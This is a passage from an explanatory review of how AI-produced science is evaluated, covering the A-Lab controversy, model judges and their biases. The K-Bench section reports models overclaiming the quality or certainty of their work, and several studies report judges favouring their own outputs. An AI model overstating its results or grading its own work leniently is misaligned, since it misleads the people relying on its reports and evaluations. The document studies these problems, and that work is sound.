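Software can also misread the data from an experiment that went well. Critics made this charge against the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (November 2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

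The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models estimated which compounds were in each powder. Automated Rietveld refinement then confirmed these estimates by adjusting a model crystal until its calculated pattern fit the measured one.

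Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected in public. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full re-examination, published in March 2024. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of these faults in 35 of the 36 results that they counted as claimed successes:

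- The fit was very poor, often missing strong peaks (18 cases).
- The model crystal in the fit was not the one predicted (8 cases).
- Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement (24 cases).
- The compound was already in the standard database (3 cases).

The most common fault is mistaking a disordered crystal for an ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two metals share the same positions at random. The predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ was ordered and should have produced a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. A long-known disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide explained the data better. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first value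 to the second, as expected with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms.

For some other targets, diffraction could not show whether the predicted compound had been made. The predicted oxide of tin, antimony and lead, for example, has almost the same diffraction pattern as a known disordered oxide. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases researchers must rule out the known compounds before claiming a new one, even when the fit is good.

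This happened partly because the targets and the patterns used to check them shared an error. The A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals that are all ordered. Its software also had data on many experimentally measured structures, but it simulated each target's reference pattern from the Materials Project. It therefore had a pattern for a disordered version of a target only if the measured structures included that version.

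Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach was very interesting but still needed a knowledgeable human to work out what the robots had made.

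In 2026, the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction*. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalyzed the patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left 4 inconclusive. Reviewers had checked this reanalysis. The team also dropped one target that had been in the training data by mistake, so they now claim 36 successes out of 57 targets.

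The correction withdraws the claim of novelty but maintains that the automated analysis was mostly right. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target. That is a reasonable test of whether the laboratory can make a given composition, but not of whether the predicted crystal exists.

Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, later raised the same difficulty about TaCr₂O₆, a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted and that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it. Newer software such as *Dara* (2025) fits several possible mixtures to a pattern instead of testing only one. Even so, *MatDiffract* (2026), which presents another such tool, still calls automated interpretation a bottleneck.

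### Outputs without a check

Many scientific outputs have no reference value and no decisive experiment. A plan is a partial exception because someone can carry it out, but a failure is hard to interpret. For example, only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. The team later made two of the missing compounds by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures, so the first failures did not mean the targets were impossible to make.

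Interpretations and choices of method are even harder to check, because code can run correctly and still rest on a poor method or lead to an overbroad conclusion, as in the two AI-written papers that experts rejected. Even HEPTABench, which requires agents to write out the derivation behind each decay rate, gives no points for the derivation because no program can grade it reliably. Evaluators who insist on ground truth must either leave such work ungraded or choose tasks that contain little of it, so the score covers a narrower range of skills than the research does.

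## Can a model grade work it could not do?

Where no program can check an output, the grade depends on what the grader knows. Bran and colleagues used this to explain why GPT-4 had preferred its own unaided answers to ChemCrow's. They wrote that when a model lacks the understanding to answer a question, it also lacks the information to evaluate answers to it. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

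1. GPT-4 did not know enough chemistry to answer the questions.
2. Grading an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.
3. Therefore GPT-4 could not grade the answers.

If the second premise is true, model judges are least reliable on the hardest research questions, which evaluators most want to test. If it is false, a judge might be useful for grading work well beyond its own abilities, as supporters of rubrics assume.

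The first premise is doubtful for one of the worst errors. The researchers thought GPT-4 could answer the paracetamol task from memory. Yet in the first preprint, the GPT-4 judge gave a 9 to the recipe with no nitrogen in it, even though ChemCrow's answer named the right ingredient. The judge's error probably came from a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it.

### When checking is easier than answering

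The second premise is false in general. If you factor 8,051 by trying primes in order, you have to reject 22 of them before you reach 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication and no knowledge of how to factor. But you have to be able to multiply, and the check works only when the answer gives the factors. If someone wrongly claims that 8,051 is prime, you have no factors to multiply and must look for them yourself.

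Some chemistry questions are like the multiplication. Suppose that the user asked for a catalyst with a thiourea group, and the answer is Takemoto's catalyst (here without its stereochemistry):

CN(C)C1CCCCC1NC(=S)Nc1cc(C(F)(F)F)cc(C(F)(F)F)c1

The thiourea group is the NC(=S)N in the middle of the string. Anyone who knows what a thiourea looks like can find it without knowing how to make one. RDKit, a free chemistry software library, can also find it by substructure matching, which searches the molecule for the group's pattern of atoms and bonds. This works even if the string starts from the sulfur atom, when the sequence NC(=S)N might not appear in it.

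The second premise does hold when the question is whether a reaction will give a certain product. Propene has three carbon atoms in a row, with a double bond at one end. Adding hydrogen bromide gives 2-bromopropane, with the bromine on the middle carbon, but in the presence of a peroxide it gives 1-bromopropane, with the bromine at the end. Both are real compounds with valid SMILES strings, and both account for every atom in the reactants, so a grader can't find a mistake by studying the answer alone. Finding it requires knowing about the peroxide effect, and a grader who knows that could have answered the question.

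A model can grade work it could not do once it is given the missing fact. If the reference answer is 2-bromopropane, for example, the grader only has to compare two structures.

### Judges with and without an answer key

BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions, shows how much a reference answer can help. In 2025, its developers combined it with 40 math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, and had six language models answer all 200. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer using a human-checked reference answer. The developers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, then had five of the six models grade the rest.

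Each judge graded with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a human. Since the judges had also answered every question, the researchers could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong.

A human reference generally made no significant difference on questions that the judge had answered correctly, but it made a very large difference on those it had not. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its kappa with the analysts dropped from 0.78 to 0.14 when it had only its own wrong answer to rely on. If chance agreement was 50%, raw agreement fell from 89% to 57%.

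For example, $1,000 at 6% interest, compounded monthly, grows to $1,061.68 in a year. A judge that compounds annually will write $1,060 in its own reference, fail the correct answer, and pass any answer that makes the same mistake.

This is fairly strong evidence that judges without a reference grade badly when they can't answer the question themselves. It also counts against the competence argument as Bran and colleagues stated it, because the same judges graded the same questions much better once they had the answers. Even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. The judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions, so they probably need references less often. But the researchers' warning that a weak judge can't reliably grade a stronger model should still apply to questions the judge gets wrong.

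One weakness of the design is that the analysts also used the human references and were told to treat them as correct. A judge given the same reference will tend to agree with the analysts even where the reference is wrong.

Mistakes of that kind can be common when a model writes the answer key. GPT-4 wrote the original references for MT-Bench, and the researchers had to correct 15 of the 40 because they were wrong or inconsistent. When the researchers altered good references so that each led to a wrong answer, the judges marked many correct answers wrong. A slightly wrong reference did more harm than no reference, or even a reference for an unrelated question. But references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so whether a reference is right matters much more than who wrote it.

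GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference, even though its instructions said that the reference is always correct. In one case, the altered reference mixed up annuities with individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o identified the error and passed the correct answer. FrontierScience similarly instructs its judge to follow the rubric even where it seems wrong, and its judge may not always comply either.

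### Chemistry judges that had the answers

Some chemistry studies report far better agreement than one would expect from the ChemCrow comparison. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ChemOrch*, describe a system that writes chemistry questions and uses software such as RDKit to work out the answers. They also checked their model judge against people:

| Task | Type of grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
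| Predict a property of a molecule | Right or wrong | 99.75% |
| Write code that uses a chemistry tool | Right or wrong | 97% |
| Answer a general chemistry question | Score | r = 0.796 |

The first two figures each rest on 400 verdicts. (For the code task, one batch's count doesn't match its percentage, so the figure may be 96.5%.)

In both tasks, the judge had a reference answer. A property question might ask whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. If the reference answer is yes and the submitted answer is no, the judge can mark it wrong without knowing any pharmacology. In the code task, the judge compared the submitted code with a correct version. Running the code would be a better test, since two correct programs can look different.

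Huang and colleagues are less clear about what the judge had for the general questions. They write that it compared answers with the ground truth on every task except descriptions of molecules, where it used an annotated description. But they describe the ground-truth comparisons as right-or-wrong verdicts, and the general questions received scores. In any case, the judge's scores explain only about 63% of the variation in the human scores, so agreement was much weaker on open-ended answers.

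*BEAR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about images of business and scientific documents, reports a similar result. Reviewers agreed with 99% of 200 verdicts from a judge that had the correct answers, and the figure was the same for the 100 science questions. The reviewers saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed, which probably raised the figure a little.

None of this contradicts the ChemCrow result, because GPT-4 had no reference answers there. An agreement rate of 99% shows that a model can tell whether two answers match, but it is very little evidence of whether the model knows any chemistry.

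### Judging routes and mechanisms

Two of the ChemCrow researchers, Andres Bran and Philippe Schwaller, later became much more optimistic about model judges. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (2025), Bran, Neukomm and colleagues start from the view that language models are good at analyzing chemistry but bad at writing valid structures, so they let conventional software propose the chemistry and use the model only to judge it. This approach makes sense only if a model can grade work it could not do.

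In their first test, a chemist asks for a route with a certain feature, such as forming a particular ring early. Route-planning software generates many routes to the target molecule. The model reads each route as a series of SMILES strings and scores how well it fits the request. To test these scores, the researchers wrote a short program for each request. If the request is for an early ring, the program finds the reaction that forms the ring and gives the route more points the earlier that reaction comes.

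Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, matched the programs best. GPT-4o mini did no better than chance, even on short routes. All the models had trouble with the longest routes (up to 50 reactions), often because they lumped reactions together and overlooked details.

These requests are more like the thiourea question than the propene question. The structures show where a ring forms, so a short program can score it. A route can fit the request perfectly and still include a reaction that doesn't work.

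The second test takes more chemical judgment. A reaction mechanism is the series of electron movements that turns the ingredients into the product. At each of 82 steps in 12 known mechanisms, the judge gave separate scores to the correct next step and to five alternatives. It succeeded if the correct step scored higher than all the others. Averaged over the 82 steps, the success rates were:

| Judge | Success rate |
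|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right every time on three of the simplest reactions, but only 42% of the time on its worst one. Adding a written description of the mechanism helped the weaker judges most.

However, the judge saw the actual product of each reaction and all the correct steps so far, which someone grading a new synthesis would not have. It therefore never had to decide whether the ingredients would give that product. The researchers also didn't ask the models to write the routes or mechanisms themselves. The results therefore show that some models can judge such steps fairly well, but not that they can judge steps they couldn't have worked out.

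The 2025 preprint compares the judges mainly with programs and known mechanisms. A comparison with chemists followed when the journal *Matter* published the work in April 2026. EPFL, the researchers' university in Switzerland, reports in its announcement *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* that 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations in a double-blind study and agreed with the model's assessments 71.2% of the time on average.

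If each evaluation was a choice between two options, that level of agreement is a kappa of about 0.42. EPFL doesn't report the number of options or how often the chemists agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors.

Model judges still did better here than in the ChemCrow study, where GPT-4 and the chemists preferred different systems. The models were newer, but the task was also easier in some ways. The judge had a specific request to check each route against, and all the routes came from software in the same format, so it never had to compare a fluent answer with a terse one.

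In its *SureRoute technical report* (2026), the drug-discovery company XtalPi reports that even frontier models often produce confident, professionally worded routes that nobody could carry out. It also warns against letting a model score its own routes, especially when developers train on the best-scoring ones, because the same failure then returns. XtalPi developed SureRoute to address this problem, so the company has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but the warning fits what happened on BFF-Bench when judges relied on their own answers.

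### Giving the judge tools

A judge that doesn't know a fact could also look it up or compute it. For the thiourea question, it could call RDKit and get a reliable answer. RDKit would then do nearly all the grading, and the judge would only choose which check to run. That may be a very good use of a model judge.

For the propene question, the judge would need a database or a program that predicts reactions, and these can be wrong. In the ChemOrch results, GPT-4o without tools correctly answered 22.5% of questions about the names and properties of molecules, while ChemOrch with tools answered 75% correctly. If a judge used such a system to write its own references, about a quarter of them would still be wrong, and the judge could fail up to 25 of every 100 correct answers.

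The judge would also have to use its tools properly. Huang and colleagues found that their model sometimes ignored a tool's result, especially when the result contradicted the model's prior assumptions. In other cases, it gave a tool an invalid SMILES string early on, and everything after that was wrong. Their model was answering questions, but there is no obvious reason why a judge would avoid the same failures.

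Web search did little to help the judges of research ideas in the Chicago study, but those ratings depended partly on taste, which is hard to check by searching. Search might help much more with a question like the one about propene.

The ChemCrow study and the test behind ChemOrch's 75% both used model judges to grade results that another model obtained with tools. But neither compared the same judge with and without a reference answer, or with and without tools of its own. A good test would have the same judge grade a set of such results, some known to be wrong, once with no help, once with a verified reference answer and once with its own tools. The judge should also attempt each task itself, so researchers can tell whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it when grading.

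Based on the evidence so far, the judge would probably grade short answers very well when it had the reference, and without one it would do well mainly on tasks it could solve. The benefit of giving it tools is harder to predict because it depends on how accurate they are and whether the judge relies on them when it should. The tools would also have to be independent of those that produced the results. The most informative cases would be those where a tool returned a wrong but plausible value and the model reported it faithfully. The wording would not reveal the mistake, so a judge could catch it only if it had the right value or an independent way to find it.

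## Do model judges reward presentation over correctness?

A model judge that can't check an answer may grade it on how it reads. People usually call this a bias toward fluency, but the term covers several effects. A judge might favor an answer because it is long, sounds confident, looks complete, or is worded like the judge's own writing. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reported in 2023 that judges favored longer answers and their own answers.

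Researchers can test for such effects in two ways. They can show a judge two answers with the same content but different presentation, which it should rate as equal. Or they can give the better presentation to a wrong answer and see whether the judge still picks the right one. A judge that uses presentation only to break ties will prefer the better-presented of two equivalent answers but still reject a wrong answer that is presented well.

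It is hard to change an answer's presentation without changing its content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) altered an answer in seven ways. Four used templates that left the answer untouched, but changing the length, tone or citations required a language model to rewrite it, so people had to check that the new versions seemed equally good. Keeping the content fixed is even harder with research papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a method for rewriting papers along one linguistic dimension at a time, and a central challenge is preserving the science. For example, changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes a sentence more direct but also strengthens its claim.

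### Length and formatting

A longer answer has more places for a judge to find what it is looking for, so a judge may mistake length for coverage. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

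| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers rests on six pairs out of 50 and may be chance. The preference for markdown is much stronger, and readability doesn't seem to explain it. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

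The judges could also recognize when a longer answer was better. When Soumik cut an answer short, they preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

### Confident tone and citations

People who know a subject often write about it with confidence, so a judge might treat confidence as evidence. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, set this cue against the truth. A language model rewrote wrong answers to sound certain ("It is definitively established that...") and right answers to sound hesitant. In two similar tests, the wrong answers had professional formatting or invented citations, and the right answers had neither. Each test had 500 pairs, and a judge that guessed would be right half the time:

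| Judge | Confident tone | Formatting | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% |

Tone rarely misled these judges, but citations often did. Yin and colleagues don't report how accurate the judges were on the original answers, so we can't say exactly how many errors the changes caused. But the tone and citation tests drew on the same collection of questions, and Claude was right 99% of the time in the tone test. It could evidently answer most of the questions, so the citations probably caused most of its errors in the citation test.

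Citations are also more than presentation. A real citation is evidence, so a judge has some reason to give weight to a citation it can't look up.

Soumik's and Yin's tests measured different things, so their formatting results don't necessarily conflict. Soumik's judges favored markdown when the answers didn't otherwise differ. Yin's judges, which were different models, seldom let formatting outweigh correctness on school-level math problems, presumably because they could solve them. On a research question that the judge can't solve, a formatting preference that normally only breaks ties could decide the grade.

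### Apparent completeness

An answer can also look complete because it gives a reason for everything. GPT-4's unworkable route to Takemoto's catalyst explained the purpose of each step, and the judge praised it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) isolates this effect in judges that read both images and text by adding an explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as text written to persuade.

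An explanation could lead a judge to pass more wrong answers by making them harder to tell from correct ones, or by making the judge more lenient overall. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, a more lenient judge with the same ability might pass 90% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones. A test that used only correct answers would make the explanations look helpful, even though the judge is no better at telling right from wrong.

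### Familiar wording

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Text that resembles a model's own output is easier for it to predict, and a model used as a judge may give predictable text higher scores.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models from 2024. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from other models in its family. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each token a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. They also gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support. Adjusting for predictability reduced this measured preference by 61%.

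This is a correlation, and the answers differed in more than wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed wording differences by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections without knowing which model had made each one.

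Most judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some models made better selections and some judges were stricter. After adjusting for these differences and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges.

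The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which of the ten had made a selection, and it was right about half the time. The result therefore fits the idea that self-preference depends on wording, but choosing story elements is very different from writing a synthesis plan.

### Self-preference

When judges grade ordinary text, current models still favor their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with names hidden and the order randomized. To avoid confusing self-preference with good work, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

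rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

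Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2, so ranking its own answers first every time would have produced a bias of about 1.

Doctors haven't finished grading these answers, so no one knows which rankings were right. A model that treats a certain warning as essential will include it in its own answer and reward it in others. That would produce a rank bias even if the warning were essential.

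Programming has a known right answer for such comparisons. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether a piece of code would pass particular tests, then compared their verdicts with the real results. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own code / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' code

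A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Most other judges had ratios below 2. Self-preference was much weaker on simple instructions such as "no commas", where only two of the 12 judges had ratios reliably above 1.

Pombal and colleagues found that differences in how hard the code was to judge did not explain GPT-5's ratio. But a model that misinterprets a problem may write faulty code and then miss the fault for the same reason, even if it does not favor its own style. The same kind of shared error affects synthesis-planning tools.

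Such explanations may account for much of the older evidence. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control group of matched outputs. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods. Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the medical results, because random mistakes alone wouldn't make all eight judges favor their own answers.

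### K-Bench

K-Bench shows how these effects might appear in real scientific work. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a scientific agent, and kept the 178 that all nine tested models would attempt. Each model worked in the same environment, with a command line, file tools and web search, for a total of 1,602 runs in August 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5 graded every run. They received the request, the final answer with model names removed, a summary of the log, and access to the output files. They opened an average of four files per run. They graded on a ten-point scale, where an 8 meant a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

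The judges also tagged "overclaiming" when an answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. They applied this tag in 31.4% of assessments:

| Model | Scientific accuracy | Communication | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 8.80 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 8.51 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 8.38 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 8.35 | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.85 | 8.31 | 27.5% |
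| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 7.76 | 68.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.22 | 5.43 | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 6.54 | 44.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.62 | 3.85 | 27.3% |

The model judges gave average scores of 6.22 for accuracy and 7.33 for communication, and they scored every model lower on accuracy. This is encouraging, since judges that responded only to good prose would be unlikely to mark the science down. They also gave lower overall scores to the 47.9% of runs that left no files, which averaged 5.26 compared with 6.68 for the rest.

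Differences between models are better evidence than the average gap between communication and accuracy scores, because an 8 may be easier to earn for communication than for accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash was only about one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on communication but 2.6 points behind on accuracy. Gemma scored higher than Muse Spark on communication and lower on accuracy, though more than half of Muse Spark's runs stopped before finishing, which probably lowered its communication score. Judges that are given the files and asked about accuracy can evidently distinguish good prose from what they consider good work.

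No scientist graded any of the runs, so we don't know whether scientists would consider it good work. The judges' accuracy scores are therefore untested, and the judges disagreed most on accuracy, where their scores differed by an average of 1.47 points, compared with 0.59 on communication. At least one judge tagged overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three did so in only 12.9%.

The judges ranked the models similarly, but GPT-5.6 Sol called only 22.2% of runs fully successful, while Qwen3.8 Max called 48.9% fully successful. Under majority voting, two judges outvoted a third to rate the work fully successful in 335 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the outvoted judge in 311 of them.

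Two of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, also graded their own runs. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs 7.90 and the other models' runs 5.06, a gap of 2.84 points. The other two judges gave the same runs 8.10 and 6.09, a gap of 2.01. The difference between these gaps, 0.83 points, is GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference after adjusting for its strictness. This is about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 in the final ranking. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11 points.

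GPT-5.6 Sol also gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29 and ranked it first. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as harsh on some weaker models, scoring Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 about 1.5 points below the other judges' averages, so its low score for Claude Opus 5 may not reflect a bias against its closest rival in particular. It scored GPT-5.6 Luna, from its own model family, only 0.43 points below.

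A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI's two models had by far the lowest rates of overclaiming, and a judge that gave honesty a lot of weight might reasonably have graded them more leniently. But GPT-5.6 Sol also helped assign the overclaiming tags. Scientists could settle the question by grading a few dozen of the disputed runs without knowing which model produced them.

K-Bench's four authors all work for K-Dense, which sells the agent that supplied the requests. They ran the models without the agent's specialized databases and skills, and a finding that unmodified models fall short is convenient for a company that sells a modified one. The requests are private, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

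### Remedies

Hiding the models' names is the simplest remedy, but it removes only some of the bias. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave a selection an average score of about 4.9 when told it was "your own" and 4.5 when told it came from "another language model", whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, the bias of 1.22 places appeared even though the names were hidden, and showing them on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.

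Evaluators can also mask style by rewriting every answer in a common format, as the ChemCrow researchers did before chemists graded the answers. This should reduce differences in length and formatting. But rewriting can lose content, and if a language model does it, the new wording may be especially familiar to judges from that model's family.

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps any one system from always having the better position, but it doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Evaluators can grade both orders and call a tie when the verdicts conflict, but this discards any real difference the judge had detected. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but the two answers in that test were identical, which makes a tie easy to call. Neither randomizing the order nor grading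 both orders corrects for the effects of length, tone or wording.

Warning the judge about a bias looks more promising. When Yin and colleagues warned Claude about citations and other signs of authority, its accuracy on the citation test rose from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking Claude to criticize its own verdict for the same bias raised accuracy only to 84.4%. Claude often correctly identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased.

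These gains may be misleading, because only the wrong answers in the test had citations. A judge that learned to penalize every citation would get a perfect score, but it would also mark down good scientific work for citing its sources. A fair test would also include correct answers with real citations.

Separate scores for accuracy can reveal when a well-written answer contains bad science, and a cap on the total score, like the one Radha and colleagues apply for critical physics errors, stops good writing from making up for it. But the judge's preferences can still affect the accuracy score. In the medical study, the bias was 1.22 places when judges had five explicit criteria, including accuracy, and 1.26 places when they had none. GPT-5 was also lenient toward its own code even when it judged by criteria that a program could check.

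Panels of judges from several developers help especially with self-preference, because each model's own judge has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. In the study of four model families, changing the panel's members changed 18.5% of outcomes. Excluding contestants from the panel would be safer, though in K-Bench that would have left only Qwen3.8 Max.

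Majority voting does not remove a preference that most of the judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three different developers, clearly favored markdown, so a majority vote would usually have favored it too.

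## Must the grader see how the tools were used?

Most of these remedies change how a judge reads an answer. Evaluators can also show the judge a record of the tool use, but they disagree about whether the judge needs it.

Grading only the answer takes little work and treats all methods alike. A system that recalls a boiling point gets the same grade as one that looks up the same number. It also simplifies comparison with unaided answers, which have no tool record. A grader who saw a log full of tool names would know which system wrote the answer, so the ChemCrow researchers replaced their log with a summary.

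A right answer doesn't show that the system worked it out properly. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) gives the example of two agents that reach the same answer by different routes. A benchmark that checks only the final answer scores them equally, even if one made something up along the way and was right by luck. The problem is worse for long outputs such as research papers, which consist largely of claims about work the reader can't see.

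### ChemCrow's trans-alkene

The question that Bran and colleagues put to ChemCrow five times concerns a molecule with a triple bond in its side chain. Hydrogen adds to that bond, and the catalyst determines how far the reaction goes:

| Molecule | SMILES |
|---|---|
| Starting material (triple bond) | C#Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1 |
| Product with Lindlar's catalyst (double bond) | C=Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1 |
| Product with ordinary palladium (single bond) | CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1 |

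This is the test in which the tools were right every time but the model twice called the last molecule a trans-alkene. An alkene needs a double bond between carbon atoms, and this side chain has none. Whether a grader notices depends on what it knows and what it can see:

| Grader | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program with an answer key | The SMILES strings | Passes all five runs |
| Someone who knows what palladium does to a triple bond | The explanation | Catches the error |
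| Someone who doesn't | The explanation | Probably misses it |
| Anyone who can read SMILES | The explanation and the strings | Catches the error |
| Anyone who can read SMILES | The tool record as well | Also sees that the tool was right and the model misread it |

The error is easy to miss in the explanation alone, because other reagents do turn triple bonds into trans-alkenes.

A grader could therefore catch this error without the tool record, as long as the answer included the strings. If ChemCrow had written only "a trans-alkene", only the record would have held evidence that a grader could check without knowing the reaction. The record also helps developers decide what to fix. In this case, a better reaction predictor wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

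### Where ChemToolAgent went wrong

The same distinction between tool errors and model errors helps to explain an older result that puzzled the researchers who found it. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, built a successor to ChemCrow with 29 tools and compared it with the same language models working unaided. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the scores were:

| Task | Unaided | With tools |
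|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0% | 78.0% |
| Propose ingredients for a product | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| High-school and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| College-level calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5% | 33.8% |

Tools helped enormously on specialized tasks but not on general questions. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception, since tools raised its score on the calculations from 60.7% to 65.9%.)

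These scores don't show why the tools failed to help, so a chemist and two doctoral students reviewed the agent's failures on the specialized tasks and on the high-school and college questions. On the specialized tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by neural networks. On the school and college questions, over 90% of the 64 errors came from the model's own reasoning. In each of these cases, its overall method was sound, but it made a mistake at an intermediate step, such as overlooking information in the question.

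A grader with only an answer key would mark both kinds of failure as wrong, although fixing one requires better tools and fixing the other requires a better model. Yu and colleagues examined only wrong answers, so their analysis can't show how many correct answers also involved mistakes.

### Into the Unknown

Those chemistry questions had answer keys, but *Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark with conditions set by scientists, uses problems that nobody has solved. Lee and colleagues collected 15 of them in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

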